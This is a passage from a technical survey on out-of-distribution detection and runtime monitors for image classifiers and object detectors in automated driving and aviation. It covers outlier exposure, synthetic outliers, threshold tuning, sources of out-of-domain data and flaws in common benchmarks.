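Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this in the same paper in which they tested the softmax score. They added a small detector to a classifier in three steps:

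1. They trained the classifier together with a decoder, a set of layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's activations. For this they used only in-distribution data.
2. They froze both parts, so that further training could not change them.
3. They trained a few new layers to tell ordinary inputs from distorted ones.

Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that the new layers receive the activations, the softmax output and the reconstruction error. An input can look normal in one of these and unusual in another. For example, the classifier may be confident about an image that the decoder reconstructs badly.

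For a speech recogniser, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the outliers by adding three kinds of artificial noise to the training recordings. They then tested the detector on Chinese speech and on recordings with background noise from airports, restaurants, cars and other places. Average AUROC was 97%, compared with 80% for the softmax score. On Chinese speech, which differs most from the artificial noise, AUROC was 90%, compared with 79%. For a digit classifier, they used blurred, rotated and noisy digits as outliers, and average AUROC on letters, photographs and pure noise rose from 93% to almost 100%.

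These figures measure how well the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. The background noise raised the speech recogniser's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. A monitor meant to catch the recogniser's errors would discard almost as many correct answers by rejecting all the noisy recordings as by rejecting all the clean ones.

### Outlier exposure

In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, engineers train the classifier itself to be unsure about outliers. Let $f_c(x)$ be the softmax probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, out of $k$ classes. Training minimises

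$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Bigr].$$

The first term is the usual loss, which is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the right class $y$ of a familiar image $x$. The second is a penalty for confident answers on an outlier $x'$. If the raw outputs for an outlier are 4, 1 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example, the penalty is 2.40. The penalty is lowest, at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the three classes get equal probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images, which hardly affected the classifier's accuracy.

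After this training, the monitor still raises an alarm when the softmax score is low. The training outliers came from huge collections of varied photographs, and the tests used other data sets, such as textures, scenes and artificial patterns. The table shows the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the monitor catches 95% of the test outliers.

| Classifier trained on | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
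|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Some of this improvement clearly carried over to new kinds of outlier. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its false-alarm rate in a test with icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The evidence is weaker for the other classifiers because the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million web images, which almost certainly contains textures and scenes much like those in the tests, even though Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that appeared in both the training outliers and the test sets.

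Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier improved markedly when the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but barely improved beyond 50. Reducing the web collection of outliers to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

When Hendrycks and colleagues used training photographs with added noise as outliers, the classifier learned to recognise the noise but became no better at detecting anything else. Yet noisy and blurred digits had worked well for the added detector two years earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that noise fails when the familiar data are complex, as photographs are. Another possible reason is that the added detector could also use the reconstruction error, which may respond to many kinds of unfamiliar input.

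Outliers that resemble the familiar data are useful because the network cannot tell them apart from it by a superficial cue. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the most difficult outliers, their network became better at detecting the hardest cases and slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

More recently, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several ways of using the same outliers. Shah trained a network on apple orchard photographs to tell four leaf diseases from healthy leaves. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs from the ImageNet-O collection, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other collections. The table shows AUROC.

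| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | none | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Energy score | none | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| A separate yes-or-no output for each class | none | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Outlier exposure | labelled | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Energy fine-tuning | labelled | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| An extra class for outliers | labelled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
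| WOODS | mixed with unlabelled leaves | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Energy fine-tuning adds a penalty to the usual loss if a familiar image $x$ has an energy above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$, or an outlier $x'$ has one below a limit $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2 + \max\bigl(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\bigr)^2.$$

This penalty sets the level of the energy, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. The plain energy score was no better here than the softmax score, so the improvement came from the outliers and the extra training. Accuracy on the leaves fell by about one percentage point as a result.

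Every method that used outliers did better than the softmax score on kinds of image not seen in training. But on flowers, the separate yes-or-no outputs did nearly as well as outlier exposure without using any outliers. Comparing only with the softmax score therefore makes the outliers look more valuable than they are.

The simplest method, an extra class for outliers, was almost perfect. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it uses labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same images. Its success may be due more to an easy test than to the method. The familiar images are all close-ups of apple leaves from one data set, so a network can do well by learning what those photographs look like and rejecting everything else. A leaf with an unknown disease would be a much harder test, and closer to the problem a pedestrian detector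 faces when an unfamiliar vehicle appears on an ordinary street.

### Unlabelled recordings from deployment

Outliers that engineers collect in advance may differ from those the system later meets. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) raises this objection and proposes WOODS, a method that learns from unlabelled recordings made during deployment. These recordings are a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers,

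$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)P + \pi Q,$$

and nobody has marked which are which. Training pushes the monitor to raise an alarm on as many of the recordings as possible, subject to two limits. At most a share $\alpha$ of labelled familiar images may raise a false alarm, and the classifier must remain accurate.

Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 100 outliers, and the false-alarm limit is 5%. At most about 45 of the 900 familiar recordings can trigger an alarm, so if the monitor raises 120 alarms, at least about 75 must be for outliers. Once false alarms reach the limit, the monitor can raise more alarms only by catching more outliers.

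The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the miss rate:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{share of recordings accepted} - (1-\pi)(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}{\pi}.$$

In the example, the miss rate is $(0.88 - 0.9 \times 0.95)/0.1 = 25\%$. But engineers have to know $\pi$ quite precisely. If only 8% of the recordings were outliers, the same number of alarms would mean a miss rate of 7.5%. The familiar recordings must also resemble the labelled images closely enough to have the same false-alarm rate.

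Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, pick out likely outliers from unlabelled recordings, then train a separate classifier to distinguish them from labelled familiar images. To find the outliers, they calculate how the network's weights would change if it trained on each recording with the network's own prediction as the label. They subtract the average change for the labelled images from each result and find the direction in which the remaining differences are largest overall. Recordings that lie far along this direction are treated as likely outliers. They set the cut-off so that about 95% of the labelled images fall below it.

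On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95, the share of outliers accepted, from 7.80% with WOODS to 1.88%. Du and colleagues also prove limits on the errors of both steps. The proofs require a minimum discrepancy between the recordings and the familiar data, which is an assumption about $Q$, as is the gap in the learnability theorems.

They define a miss using the same $Q$ that supplied the outliers in the recordings. The low miss rate therefore applies to kinds of outlier that have already appeared, such as snow like last winter's. *Medix* (2025) builds on the same mixture model. Shah tested WOODS on kinds of outlier that were absent from the mixture, and it did better than the softmax score but worse than outlier exposure with clean labels.

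A fleet of cars has to encounter snow before it can record any, so a human driver must be in charge at that stage. The recordings will also contain rare inputs from inside the ODD, such as a person in a carnival costume. If the filter mistakes these for outliers, the monitor learns to reject pedestrians whom the system is supposed to handle.

### Synthetic outliers

Engineers can also make outliers artificially. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), a method from 2022, fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations of the boxes in each class, draws points from the sparse outer regions, and trains the detector to treat them as outliers. These points are easy to produce, but they aren't images, so nobody can look at them to see what they represent.

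Image generators can produce outliers that people can see. In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) used the generator Stable Diffusion to paint over objects from 20 labelled classes in everyday photographs. Their instruction to the generator was either a description of an impossible version of the object, such as a melting one, or the numerical representation of the class name with random noise added. They made 5,000 images in each experiment and trained a detector to separate the painted objects from real ones by their energy. The test used 930 real photographs that contained none of the 20 classes.

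| Method | Training outliers | Unknown objects accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | none | 71.0% | 83.5% |
| Energy score | none | 56.9% | 83.7% |
| VOS | sampled activations | 47.8% | 89.0% |
| Dream-Box, described objects | painted | 59.4% | 80.4% |
| Dream-Box, noisy class names | painted | 65.0% | 79.3% |

The painted outliers did worse than the sampled ones, and no better than the energy score, which needs no outliers. Judging by the pictures, this may be because the painted objects often still looked like the original class with little noise, and stopped looking like objects with a lot of noise. Isaac-Medina and Breckon tried five noise levels and reported the one that worked best. Even at that level, some buses still looked like buses and some bottles had become unrecognisable, so the detector was learning from wrong labels.

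In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) checked their synthetic objects before training on them. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gave them 90 classes. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street scenes, either in place of a labelled object or on an empty piece of road. To check each result, they ran Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description. If it found the new object, it drew a tight box around the object. If Stable Diffusion had painted another car over a car, which happened 1,307 times, the researchers restored the original image. If the region contained no object, they ignored it.

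The final set had 10,702 images with 15,604 outliers, 16% of all labelled objects. Standard detectors were fine-tuned on this set with one additional class for outliers, then tested on real photographs of unusual objects on roads. The table compares one of these detectors with VOS and with a detector trained on the same street scenes without outliers. Each cell gives the share of unusual objects found and the number of false detections.

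| Test set | No outliers | VOS | Painted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle (557 objects) | 25.5%, 144 false | 2.9%, 17 false | 85.2%, 471 false |
| RoadAnomaly (731 objects) | 60.9%, 6,772 false | 39.8%, 2,359 false | 57.3%, 1,222 false |
| LostAndFound (1,928 objects) | 28.7%, 3,932 false | 17.3%, 921 false | 64.6%, 2,565 false |

Here VOS did far worse than painted outliers, the reverse of the Dream-Box result, probably mainly because the two results use different measures. FPR95 and AUROC count only objects around which the detector has drawn a box, while Ilyas and colleagues also counted the objects it ignored. VOS trains the detector to judge its boxes better, but not to draw boxes around objects it would otherwise ignore. A monitor that examines only the detector's boxes cannot catch those objects, so improving its score would not help, but training the detector with outliers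 can.

The detectors also beat the best earlier method on the same benchmark, a detector that uses written descriptions to find unusual objects. Average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections and tighter boxes, rose from 48.5 to 57.6 on RoadObstacle and from 22.7 to 29.4 on RoadAnomaly.

To test whether the detector had only learned to recognise the outlier classes used in training, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 that also occurred in the test sets and retrained it. Average precision fell from 48.7 to 47.2 on RoadObstacle, from 26.0 to 25.8 on RoadAnomaly and from 32.0 to 30.5 on LostAndFound. Removing 20 classes that did not occur in the test sets lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5 points. With a different detector, removing the irrelevant classes reduced performance slightly more than removing the relevant ones on two of the test sets. Most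 of the benefit therefore did not depend on training with the same kinds of object that appeared in the tests.

This is the best evidence so far that such training carries over to new kinds of object, but it has limits. The detectors had already learned from large general image collections, which contain many animals and household objects, so the removed classes weren't entirely new to them. A detector with the same initial training but no painted outliers did much worse, so the outliers helped the other detectors apply what they had already learned. A system without such broad initial training might gain less. The experiment also covers only objects, so it doesn't show how the detectors would behave in conditions such as fog.

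The extra class lowered average precision on ordinary objects by 2.0 points overall and by 3.5 for bicycles, partly because the generator had painted over some of the few bicycle examples. Using a quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit and lowered average precision on ordinary objects by only 0.4 points. On RoadObstacle, average precision rose from 12.0 without outliers to 46.4 with a quarter of them and 48.7 with all of them.

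### Choosing the threshold

Engineers can use outliers to choose a monitor's threshold even if they train the monitor only on in-domain data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studied whether this helps against unanticipated threats. Its monitors had to catch the model's errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

They took three image data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two networks for each, and four monitors for each network: the softmax score, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and clustered boxes. That makes 24 monitors. Each faced nine threats in turn:

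- three data sets with unknown classes
- three kinds of altered image (brighter, pixelated and blurred)
- three kinds of adversarial attack

For each threat, the study used four tuning sets to choose the threshold. The first contained only in-distribution images. The second added images of the target threat, the one in the test. The third instead added images of the other eight threats, and the fourth added images of all nine. The test always used new in-distribution images and new images of the target threat. This gave 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 experiments.

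The experiments first used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real errors) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image.

For example, suppose a tuning set has 80 errors and 20 correct answers. A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.89. A monitor that catches 60 errors with 5 false alarms has a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.92 and an F1 score of 0.83. F1 is higher for the useless monitor because F1 doesn't count the correct answers a monitor accepts.

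Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first repeated examples from the smaller group until errors and correct answers were roughly balanced, and then used F1. They also tried replacing F1 with the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. In the example, the monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0, and the other has one of 0.75. Balanced F1 generally led to monitors that caught more errors, and the g-mean to monitors with fewer false alarms.

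In the study, monitors did worse when the threat was not known in advance. Tuning with in-distribution images and the target threat gave the best results, by a statistically significant margin. However, once the tuning set contained the other eight threats, adding the target made no significant difference, because its images were too small a part of the mixture.

The second question was whether including other threats helps when the real one is unknown. It helped with balanced F1 but made the results worse with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach: in-distribution images with the g-mean, and other threats with balanced F1. In-distribution images were clearly better by g-mean ($p = 3 \times 10^{-10}$), but the two approaches did not differ significantly by F1 ($p = 0.2$). Dang and colleagues advise tuning on in-distribution data alone if the threat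 is unknown. If a safety analysis has identified a specific threat, they advise adding data for that threat and leaving out unrelated ones.

These comparisons rank the tuning sets over 216 cases, so they do not show how large the differences usually are. One example of their size comes from a Mahalanobis monitor under an adversarial attack, a case the researchers chose because the tuning sets led to especially different results.

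| Tuning set | Balanced F1: errors caught | Balanced F1: correct answers rejected | g-mean: errors caught | g-mean: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution only | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| Plus the target threat | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| Plus the other threats | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

The monitor's score is the same throughout, with an AUROC of 0.85, so the choice of tuning data and measure alone determined whether it missed 3% or 39% of the errors. None of these thresholds would suit a car, since even the lowest false-alarm rate is 16%. Both measures balance missed errors against false alarms, so an engineer with a fixed limit on false alarms would need a different objective.

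The "in-distribution only" set also contained examples to reject, because the networks were wrong on 7% to 27% of ordinary test images. The advice to use in-distribution data alone therefore applies to monitors meant to detect model errors, but not to those meant to detect conditions outside the ODD, because in-domain data contain no examples of such conditions.

Variety in the data helped Ilyas and colleagues in training but did harm here, in tuning a threshold. This is probably because a network has millions of adjustable weights and can learn to recognise penguins without changing how it treats sofas, while a threshold is a single number and has to be a compromise between all the threats in the tuning set. If blurred images need a threshold of 3 and an attack needs one of 8, a value in between may suit neither.

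### Tuning a monitor to a stated objective

If the best threshold depends on the threat, engineers have to decide which threats matter most. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a software tool that requires engineers to state this choice. The user supplies a network, its in-distribution data and an objective, for example to catch as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool then searches for good settings for one or all of its 19 monitors, either by trying random settings, going through a grid of values or improving the settings step by step.

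Users can also name several kinds of outlier. The tool then generates different sets of weights for them, tunes a monitor for each set, and shows how much a gain on one kind reduces performance on another. It produces altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones, automatically, but users have to choose any other outlier data sets themselves. The tool measures performance on a validation set during the search and keeps a separate test set for the final evaluation.

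In one experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors of a digit classifier to catch small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 while accepting at least 70% of digits. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Monitor | Ordinary digits accepted | Photographs caught | Clothing caught | Blurred digits caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian voting | 71% | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| Energy score | 97% | 17% | 51% | about 6% |
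| Boxes | 91% | 0% | 1% | about 10% |

The voting monitor of Hashemi and colleagues reached its objective, and the improvement extended to images of clothing but not to blurred digits. The monitor raised an alarm for only 20% of blurred digits, compared with 29% of ordinary ones.

The other two monitors accepted far more digits than the objective required and caught few or no photographs. A stricter threshold on the energy score would have caught more. The settings for every monitor in this experiment came from a random search, which can miss good ones, so a poor result may reflect the search rather than the monitor.

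The tuning objective can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Azeem and colleagues found that the energy score was better than Gaussian voting on noisy and blurred digits when they tuned the monitors for Japanese characters, but worse when they tuned them for photographs. A published comparison of monitors is therefore of little use unless it specifies what each monitor was tuned to catch.

### Learning the boundary or learning the list

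Out-of-domain data can help engineers decide where a monitor's boundary should lie, which they cannot determine from in-domain data alone. In the earlier example with two neurons, if a labelled image of a bin fell midway between the two clusters, it would be evidence that the monitor should reject that point. Out-of-domain data can also help engineers choose which layer to monitor and which monitor to use.

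A monitor given out-of-domain data may learn those outliers and fail on others, which is the argument for withholding the data. This happened with the classifier that learned to recognise added noise, and in part with the voting monitor, which caught photographs but missed blur. Dang and colleagues add that engineers would normally include any threat they know in advance when they train the perception model, which leaves the monitor to deal with the threats they don't know.

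That argument is less convincing for the ODD. A few hundred images may be enough for a monitor to learn to recognise snow, but far too few to train a detector that reliably finds pedestrians in it. A manufacturer may also have decided not to support snow at all. In both cases the monitor still has to recognise snow, so withholding the best examples of it would make little sense.

On balance, the experiments favour training with outliers, provided that they are varied and correctly labelled. Several showed large improvements on kinds of outlier that were absent from training. But the benefit depends on the training method. On street scenes, the detector trained with VOS made fewer false detections than the one trained without outliers, but it also found fewer of the unusual objects. For setting the threshold, the evidence favours data on specific, identified threats over a general mixture.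 Neither result provides much evidence about weather.

Engineers cannot test a monitor on the same data they used to build or tune it. One reason is that a setting can score well on that data by chance. Suppose they compare 20 settings on 20 snow images, and each setting catches half of all snow images in the long run. If the results are independent, the best setting will catch about 14 of the 20 on average. The engineers would then report a detection rate of 70% for a monitor that will catch 50% of snow images on the road.

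Testing a monitor on new images of the same kind as those used to tune it shows only how it handles a known threat. Dang and colleagues point out that many studies split one set of outliers into tuning and test sets, which amounts to assuming that the threat is known. The results they report suggest that this makes monitors look better than they would be against a new threat.

A method's measured benefit can depend a lot on whether it was tuned to the test outliers. One earlier method used an image generator to make outliers near the classifier's decision boundary, and its designers tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier. When Hendrycks and colleagues used one setting for all kinds, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%.

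Engineers can measure how well training on some kinds of outlier carries over to others by leaving out one kind at a time. A manufacturer with images of snow, fog, heavy rain, darkness and hail could train a monitor on four of these conditions and test it on the fifth, then repeat the process until each has been left out once. If the monitor catches 90% of hail images after training on hail but only 40% without it, the manufacturer should expect a rate closer to 40% for conditions it has not thought of. It can then train the final monitor on all five. The estimate describes how well this way of building a monitor works, and it applies to the final monitor only if new conditions differ from the five about as much as the five differ from one another.

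## Where can out-of-domain data come from, and how can it mislead?

To train and test a monitor on snow, fog, darkness or hail, a manufacturer needs images of them. It can record them on the road, alter existing images, simulate the conditions, or use photographs that other people collected for other purposes. *Post hoc Scenario based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites a safety standard that recommends several methods, including fleet tests, field experience and simulation, for judging how an automated car performs in untested hazardous conditions. Each source is incomplete, and some test sets contain images that do not belong in them.

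### Recordings from the road

Cheng and colleagues propose collecting out-of-domain data before the ODD takes effect. A manufacturer first sells its cameras and software as a driver-assistance feature, which owners may use in all reasonable situations. Later it upgrades the feature to automated driving and restricts the ODD, for example to dry daylight. By then the fleet has recorded many images of rain and darkness. For statistical tests, Cheng and colleagues suggest using everything that cars with the same configuration record over a long period, such as a year. If the monitor accepts an image from outside the ODD, engineers have found a bug.

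These recordings come from the right cameras and, unlike any other source, show real weather about as often as drivers meet it. But the worst conditions will be scarce, because people stay at home in a blizzard or switch the assistance off. Human drivers also slow down in fog, and an automated car at a different speed would record different images. If the manufacturer replaces the camera during the upgrade, the old recordings will no longer match the new camera's images.

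Collecting data this way also puts people at risk, because owners use the feature in conditions that the manufacturer later excludes. The crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA lists involved a driver-assistance system.

### Images that turn out to lie outside the ODD

Engineers may already have out-of-domain data without knowing it. The runway images that Dario and colleagues used come from LARD, a public data set made for vision-based landing, with synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. Their written ODD has four conditions:

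- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, without fog or rain.

The cone is the set of six ranges that the ODD monitor checks. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images met these limits, even though the data set was made for this task.

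Dario and colleagues had no weather data and could check only the cone, so fewer than 7,868 images may meet all four conditions.

About 20% of the test images were also outside the cone. A tester who assumed that every image was in-domain would have measured a false-alarm rate of about 20% for a perfect ODD monitor. So someone has to check each image against the written ODD, whatever the data set's name or purpose suggests.

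The 4,344 excluded images could serve as out-of-domain test data, with the runways already labelled. They show approaches that are too high, too low, too far to one side or too tilted, but they cannot represent fog or darkness. They may not be much harder for the runway detector, since the published figures imply that it was wrong on about 22% of the test images outside the cone and 20% of those inside it. An ODD boundary marks the limit of the conditions in which the designers promise that the system works, and the model does not necessarily get worse beyond it.

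### Artificial fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues also artificially altered the 2,212 test images, using five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The table shows how often the runway detector was wrong. It was wrong 20.2% of the time on the unaltered images.

| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
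| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Corrupting existing images takes almost no effort, and the original labels still apply because the runway's position in the image doesn't change. Engineers can also compare the same scene with and without the corruption, which road recordings rarely allow.

The table does not show that the detector copes with fog. "Severe" is a filter setting that does not correspond to a visibility in metres. Real fog hides distant things first, and a filter can imitate this only if it has data on the distance to each part of the scene. Real fog might completely hide the runway from three nautical miles away. The filter also leaves out other changes that come with fog, such as wet surfaces and runway lights.

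Not all of these images are out-of-domain. Fog violates the written ODD, but noise or blur from a defective camera violates none of the four conditions. An image with such noise or blur is therefore out-of-distribution but may still be inside the ODD.

Artificial changes can also be too easy to recognise. A simple monitor that checks four properties of the image, including its brightness and amount of edge detail, rejected 99.8% of the images with mild noise but only 20% of those with mild frosted blur. A tester who used only noise would wrongly think this monitor nearly perfect.

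### Simulations that search for failures

Engineers can also learn an ODD monitor from simulated failures, as mentioned earlier. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A neural network estimates from a wing-mounted camera how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. They proceeded in four steps:

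1. They described the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenes and their probabilities. The time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, turned by up to 30 degrees.
2. A toolkit called VerifAI drew situations from this description and ran the whole system in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
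3. They cut the recordings into short segments and labelled each by what happened next. A segment was safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. The delay gives the system time to react to an alarm.
4. From 500 runs they learned a decision tree that predicts the label. They weighted the errors so that the tree would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger.

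The tree does not use the camera image, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the network. Its first version relied on the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position.

This first monitor raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. Few engineers would think to exclude fine weather from a written ODD. Even with the monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor could not learn this pattern because its inputs did not include skid marks. After Torfah and colleagues added them, a new monitor handed control to a simulated human pilot after ten time steps on skid marks and switched back to TaxiNet afterwards.

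Torfah and colleagues also suggest refining such a monitor with counterexamples, in this case the monitor's misses and false alarms in the simulator. A later paper, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, investigates this kind of refinement for automated driving, using monitors that predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

"ODD" has a different meaning there: the conditions in which using the network does not endanger safety, which engineers have to discover rather than specify in advance. Clear afternoons could be within the specification but outside the learned ODD. In that case, retraining the network is an alternative to raising an alarm. Retraining removed the problem with shadows in earlier work on TaxiNet.

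*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) stresses that the failures are also failures of the whole system. If the network briefly misjudges the distance and the aircraft recovers, the run is still safe. Labels for whole runs are well suited to a safety argument, but they do not show which individual images the network misread.

A search can find failures only in situations that someone has described, and the TaxiNet description includes no snow, night or second aircraft. TaxiNet was also trained on images from the same simulator, so the experiment does not show how the monitor would perform with a real camera.

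### Photographs from unrelated data sets

Researchers most often take out-of-domain test images from a public data set with different contents, as in the demonstration that tested a digit classifier on clothing. Such images can represent objects that the model has no class for. Researchers can learn little from them about the limits of an ODD, because nobody chose them with those limits in mind. A monitor can also score well on them just by recognising a difference in style, as may have happened in the test with apple leaves.

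*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) ranks out-of-distribution detection tests by how much the familiar and unfamiliar images have in common. A "far" test might compare digits with photographs, while a "near" test compares two sets of similar photographs with different classes. In an "adjacent" test, the same face might appear with a known and an unknown expression. The paper argues that existing far and near tests do not give enough safety assurance for applications in which known and unknown inputs overlap heavily. This seems to apply to a street in drizzle, which looks much like the same street when dry.

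Labels in public data sets can also be wrong. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. One project relabelled its 50,000 validation images and marked 474 as showing none of the classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, re-examined these 474 and found that 197 (42%) did show one of the classes, while another 72 remained unclear.

Two annotators judged each image independently, using an AI-generated description, a reverse image search and examples of the most similar classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they discarded the image unless all three agreed. They applied the same procedure to 2,123 images that the earlier project had marked as uncertain, and ended up with 655 confirmed unknowns.

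With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and monitor tested accepted at least 51% of these unknowns. For the best classifier, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier test set whose makers had also inspected every image. The new images are hard partly because someone had originally mistaken each of them for a known class. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a monitor has fewer differences in style to use.

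### Known objects among the unknown

The usual test for monitors of object detectors has similar faults, according to *FindMeIfYouCan*. *VOS* introduced the test in 2022. Testers train one detector on Pascal VOC, a data set with 20 everyday classes, and another on BDD100k, a data set of driving scenes. They then run both on photographs from two other data sets, COCO and OpenImages. They assume that these photographs contain none of the classes each detector was trained on, so they count every detection there as wrong. They count every detection on each detector's own test images as correct.

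A manual check found people in 106 of the supposedly out-of-domain photographs and dining tables in 142, although both are Pascal VOC classes. The tables were missed because the labels covered only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

If the detector correctly finds a person in such a photograph, the test counts the detection as an error. It then credits the monitor for rejecting the detection and records a miss if the monitor accepts it. In a car, this scoring would reward a monitor for rejecting the correct detection of a real pedestrian.

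### Objects that never enter the score

The detectors also drew no boxes in many of the photographs. After training on driving scenes, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, drew none in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. After training on Pascal VOC, the figures were 27% for OpenImages and 36% for COCO.

Photographs without a box do not affect AUROC or FPR95. Suppose a tester has 100 photographs, each with one unknown animal, and the detector draws a single box in 41 of them. If the monitor rejects 39 of those boxes, the tester will report that it catches 95%, but it has caught at most 39 of the 100 animals. The number may be lower, because a box may not be around the animal. In one photograph, the detector missed the camels and reported a car that was not there, and a monitor that rejected the "car" would have counted as successful.

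The 59% is not a rate of dangerous omissions, however, because a detector for driving scenes does not need to report a spoon. The test's weakness is that it leaves out any object the detector overlooks, whether that is a spoon or an animal in the road.

### Near, far and farther objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* offers a repaired version of the test with 7,767 photographs. It removes images that contain known classes, first automatically by their labels and then by eye. For the detectors trained on Pascal VOC, it divides the remaining images into "near" objects, which resemble a known class, and "far" ones. Zebras are near because they resemble horses, and bears because they resemble dogs. It then adds more photographs to both groups, each also checked by eye. The photographs for the detectors trained on driving scenes form a third group, "farther", because they are less similar to the training data,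 as measured by a standard image-comparison model.

The repaired test also uses the labelled position of every unknown object. Each object has one of three outcomes. The monitor flags it as unknown ($T$), the system mistakes it for a known class ($M$), or the detector ignores it ($I$). A box counts as being on the object if the two overlap by a ratio of at least 0.5. Then

$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{T}{T+M+I}, \qquad \text{normalised open-set error} = \frac{M}{T+M+I}.$$

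The share of ignored objects is 100% minus the unknown recall and the open-set error. In the example with 100 animals, if all 41 boxes are around animals, the unknown recall is 39%, the open-set error is 2%, and the detector has ignored the other 59%.

The table gives results on the COCO photographs for three detectors, each with monitors described earlier. The first number in each cell is the unknown recall and the second is the open-set error. Each monitor's threshold accepts 95% of familiar detections.

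| Detector and monitor | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, softmax score | 10.2% / 33.5% | 5.2% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, energy score | 24.8% / 16.0% | 9.9% / 9.8% | 3.0% / 2.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis distance | 0.2% / 44.6% | 0.1% / 20.6% | 3.1% / 2.0% |
| YOLOv8, softmax score | 11.0% / 32.3% | 5.7% / 18.7% | 1.0% / 4.6% |
| YOLOv8, energy score | 3.0% / 43.6% | 2.7% / 23.2% | 0.4% / 5.3% |
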